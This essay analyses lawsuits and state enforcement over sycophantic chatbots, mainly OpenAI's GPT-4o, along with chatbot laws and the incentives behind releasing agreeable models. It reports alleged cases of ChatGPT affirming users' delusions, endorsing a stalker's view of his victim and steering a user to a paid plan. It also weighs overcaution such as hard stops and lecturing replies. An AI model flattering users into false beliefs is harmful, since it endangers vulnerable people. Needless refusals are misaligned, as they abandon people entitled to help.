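Courts can make a company pay for harm it doesn't measure. Roger Traynor, a justice of California's Supreme Court, made the classic argument for this in a case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle. As SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains, he reasoned that manufacturers can guard against dangers the public cannot foresee, and can treat insurance against them as a cost of doing business.

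Michael Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder, sued OpenAI in July 2026. No court has tested his allegations, which appear in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). By late 2024 he had told ChatGPT about his diagnosis and medication. On 1 March 2025 he wrote that he believed he was the "son of man" but could not really believe it, and worried that he was "just in a crazy delusion". GPT-4o allegedly talked him out of this worry, telling him that he might have a divine calling and that doubt was part of the journey. Weeks later he attempted suicide and survived.

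Lines claims that GPT-4o had a defective design. Under California law, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Lines argues that nobody expects a chatbot to encourage delusions in a crisis. He also argues that OpenAI could have built a safer chatbot, since it already made ChatGPT refuse some requests that might infringe copyright. By October 2025, ChatGPT was also refusing to speak to him as God.

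The second test resembles the trade-off between retention and challenge, because a jury would have to weigh the harm of an agreeable design against any benefit to users. Memory could count on either side. Lines alleges that ChatGPT used its stored information about him to hold his interest, but he also says the same information should have alerted OpenAI that he was ill.

Lines also claims that OpenAI failed to warn him. In California, a manufacturer must warn people about dangers it knew or could have known about. Lines argues that a warning would have made him more sceptical and led his family to watch his use. This claim puts less pressure on the company, because it could add a notice and leave the chatbot just as agreeable. Notices also have limits, since even users who knew about sycophancy sometimes spiralled into false beliefs in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues.

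For either claim, Lines must show that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in his injuries. OpenAI can point out that he had a manic episode on a flight on 10 February, before any of these exchanges. Lines can reply that a chatbot may worsen an illness it did not cause.

A woman whose former boyfriend stalked her filed the second lawsuit, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), in April. She alleges that GPT-4o endorsed his supposed cure for sleep apnoea, rated him a "level 10 in sanity" and wrote clinical-looking reports that portrayed her as abusive. She also says that OpenAI's automated system deactivated his account in August 2025 and that an employee restored it the next day.

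Her lawyers claim that OpenAI designed GPT-4o "to never say no". But in an email they quote, the man recalled that ChatGPT used to tell him he was "metabolically broken", and that it changed its assessment after thousands of hours of input from him. If that is accurate, the chatbot first challenged him and later gave way. A company would need to test very long conversations to find this fault.

The man was a paying subscriber who felt that ChatGPT had listened to him, so he would count as a success by any measure of retention, even though someone else says she suffered.

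### OpenAI's defences and the rulings so far

Many other suits are under way. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued in August 2025. Seven more suits followed in November, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. In February 2026 a California judge coordinated twelve cases. The Superior Court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists one by Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a great mathematical discovery. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen suits by July and that plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50.

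One lawsuit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. His mother's estate alleges that OpenAI instructed ChatGPT "not to challenge false premises" (Fortune, 2025). If true, this would be much stronger evidence of a deliberate choice than the tone of any reply.

OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The label matters because strict liability, under which a plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness, applies to products, and courts have usually treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). If OpenAI won this argument, Lines and the stalking victim would lose their strict liability claims but could still pursue their negligence claims.

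A company can also argue that the US constitution protects a chatbot's words as speech, or protects users' right to receive them. Character.AI made this argument when the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide, sued it. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her case proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. On speech, the judge said only that she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage. Tech Justice Law goes too far when it interprets the ruling to mean that a chatbot's output is not protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the judge's decision.

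She also distinguished defects in the app from the ideas it expresses. Sycophancy is hard to classify as one or the other, because a company produces it through training, which is a design choice, but the harm comes from what the chatbot tells people.

OpenAI has also blamed misuse, arguing in the Raine case that the teenager deliberately bypassed its safety filters, according to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions*. A California statute bars companies, including OpenAI, from arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously, but they can still dispute what caused the harm.

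No reported ruling against OpenAI decides whether an agreeable chatbot is defective. In the stalking case, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account blocked and hand over his chat logs (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). OpenAI said it had suspended the account as soon as it learned of the situation, the day before the woman sued, but she says she had reported him in November. In another case, a federal judge let a suit by Soelberg's estate continue alongside one by his mother's estate, but did not rule on whether ChatGPT caused either death (Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

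### Would lawsuits change a release decision?

A company will weigh lawsuits only by the money it expects to lose. Suppose an agreeable version would earn an extra $50 million a year and seriously harm 140 more people, and that a court would value each person's harm at $5 million. If one in ten sues and three in ten of those win, the company would pay damages in about four cases, or $21 million. It would still profit from releasing the version, even though the total harm would be $700 million. Punitive damages, which both Lines and the stalking victim are seeking, could make the release unprofitable.

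Delusions make this gap worse, because someone who still believes in his formula has no reason to sue. The people most likely to sue are those who have recovered and the families of those who have died.

Liability can also discourage a company from looking for harm. Lines's lawyers use OpenAI's estimate of how many users show possible signs of psychosis or mania as evidence that the company knew of the danger. (They put the number at 800,000 a week rather than 560,000.) A company that never publishes such a figure gives plaintiffs less to quote. Ignorance is only a partial defence in California, since the duty to warn covers dangers a company could have known about. A law requiring every company to measure and publish the figure would remove the incentive to avoid collecting it.

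Lawsuits can also reveal facts that companies keep private. For example, a court could order OpenAI to disclose how much HH raised daily return visits.

### State and federal enforcement

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. The complaint, *Office of the Attorney General, State of Florida v. OpenAI Global* (2026), alleges that OpenAI makes money when ChatGPT affirms "whatever users tell it", because this leads to longer conversations, which provide training data and lead people to buy more expensive subscriptions. In its clearest example, ChatGPT allegedly told a user named Brooks that he needed a paid plan to work out his theory fully, and he upgraded immediately.

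Florida's general evidence is weaker. The state cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no", but many of those users may have been right. An analysis by a former OpenAI safety researcher is more informative, because it found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages even though he was wrong about his central claim. OpenAI responded to Florida's suit by describing ChatGPT as a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use for legitimate purposes, according to ABC7's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*.

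On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, alleged that the company had built in "a trained tendency toward agreement that overwhelms existing safety guardrails". According to her press release, quoted in RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026), the aim was to maximise compulsive use among minors.

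The states accuse OpenAI of deceiving consumers about safety and of creating a public nuisance. To prove deception, a state generally doesn't have to show that ChatGPT caused a particular person's delusion. But OpenAI could respond to that charge by making more modest safety claims without changing ChatGPT. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states also want courts to order changes to the chatbot and to recover the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed. Recovering profits would counter the commercial pressure most directly, because OpenAI would lose what it gained by keeping those users.

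Legal settlements could be large enough to change a company's decision about a release. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims over child safety on its social networks, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. That is six times OpenAI's annualised advertising revenue at its December peak.

However, much of this enforcement concerns children. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, and Arab News notes that the states' allegations may all predate it. Lines, Brooks and Soelberg were all adults, and a company could satisfy a court by protecting teenagers while leaving the adult version sycophantic.

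The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, began an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm. Those questions cover both sides of the trade-off, but the inquiry focuses on children and teenagers. It is also a study, so it cannot itself impose penalties.

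In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs, ConsumerAffairs reports. The letter was not binding, but it went to OpenAI, its main rivals, and companion apps such as Replika.

### What the laws cover

California, New York and Utah have laws specifically about chatbots. The European Union has a broader law that could apply to some of the same behaviour.

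| Law | Main requirements | Agreement with delusions |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 (in force since January 2026) | Companion chatbots must disclose that they are AI if users could be misled, and have a procedure for suicidal users. Known minors get reminders to take breaks and protection from sexual images. | Not mentioned |
| New York's companion law (November 2025) | Companion chatbots must try to detect suicidal thoughts and regularly remind users that they are not human. | Not mentioned |
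| Utah's mental health chatbot law (May 2025) | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and companies face limits on advertising and on sharing users' data. | Not mentioned |
| The EU's AI Act (bans in force since February 2025) | AI must not exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social situation in ways that distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. | Possibly covered, if the agreement exploits an illness and changes what the person does |

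A companion chatbot could comply with California's SB 243 while telling a man every day that his formula breaks all encryption, because encouraging a delusion is not by itself a violation. The chatbot would have to refer him to a crisis service if he mentioned suicide, and remind him that it was an AI if he might think otherwise. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Legislators dropped an earlier provision against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals to increase engagement.

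Utah's law comes closest to addressing the trade-off. It gives companies a legal defence if they follow a written policy that, among other things, puts users' mental health and safety ahead of engagement metrics and profit. But it applies only to chatbots that offer something like therapy, and OpenAI can say that ChatGPT is for general use.

Legislators have good reason not to ban agreement with false beliefs, because a government would have to decide which beliefs are false, and Lines's belief was religious. A law could avoid much of this problem by requiring companies to run standard test conversations, similar to crash tests for cars, and publish how often each model endorses a delusion. Companies would then have to compete on this rate, which their A/B tests don't currently measure.

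### Would liability make chatbots lecture everyone?

Lawyers worried about liability may prefer a chatbot that refuses too often, because a man whose delusion ChatGPT encouraged is probably more likely to sue than a woman whose true claim about a tracking device it doubted.

Some plaintiffs ask for blunt measures. Lines argues that a careful company would have added "hard stops" to conversations about suicide and self-harm, and the November suits sought something similar. Ending a conversation is a reasonable response to a request for a copyrighted book, but it could leave a suicidal person alone in the middle of the night.

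If a company used a hard stop for delusions, it would mostly stop the wrong people. Signs of psychosis or mania are so rare that even a fairly accurate detector might be right in only about 6% of its alarms. The company would then cut off about 16 people by mistake for each one it meant to protect.

The objection is weaker against challenge in general, because users already push back when a chatbot lectures them. Fortune notes that some people thought the changes in GPT-5 had gone too far, and OpenAI soon made it warmer. Users seldom push back when a chatbot confirms a false belief, because they don't know the belief is false. Liability therefore adds pressure where the market provides little. A company facing pressure from both has a reason to look for replies that are neither sycophantic nor preachy, and Claude Opus 4.5's high scores for both safety and warmth suggest that such replies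 are possible.

California's risk-benefit test also limits the danger, because it takes the drawbacks of a safer design into account. A plaintiff would struggle to show that OpenAI should have adopted a design that lectures a billion people. Regulators could help by testing how chatbots respond to true claims as well as false ones.

### Would users move to less careful rivals?

If courts or regulators restrain one company, its users can switch to another. Whether the restraint still helps depends on how many at-risk users leave and what they find elsewhere.

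Suppose a company's chatbot reinforces delusions in 15% of risky conversations, a rival's does so in 36%, and a lawsuit makes the company cut its rate to 2%. (Transluce found rates from about 2% to 36% among the newest models.) If a share *d* of the company's at-risk users moves to the rival, the average rate for these users becomes 2 + 34*d* per cent. This exceeds the original 15% if more than about 38% of them leave, in which case the lawsuit does more harm than good.

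Nobody has measured *d*. Habit and memory keep many people from switching, but the people who most want agreement have the strongest reason to switch. The calculation changes if the rival also faces pressure. If the rival had to cut its rate to 10%, the average would be lower than before even if everyone switched.

If the whole industry is under pressure to challenge users more, each company also loses fewer users by doing so. Suppose a company would lose 3% of its users if it alone challenged them more, but only 0.5% if its rivals did the same, because most people who would have left would have no more agreeable chatbot to switch to. The company might accept the smaller loss even if it would have rejected the larger one.

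The lawsuits are spreading beyond OpenAI. Character.AI has settled with families, and Edelson PC is representing another family in a suit over Google's Gemini, according to The Decoder. The eight states say OpenAI has nearly half the US market, but they sued only OpenAI, so an order in those cases would not bind its competitors. A statute could bind every company that sells chatbots in a state, but it would do little about people who download a free model and run it on their own computers.
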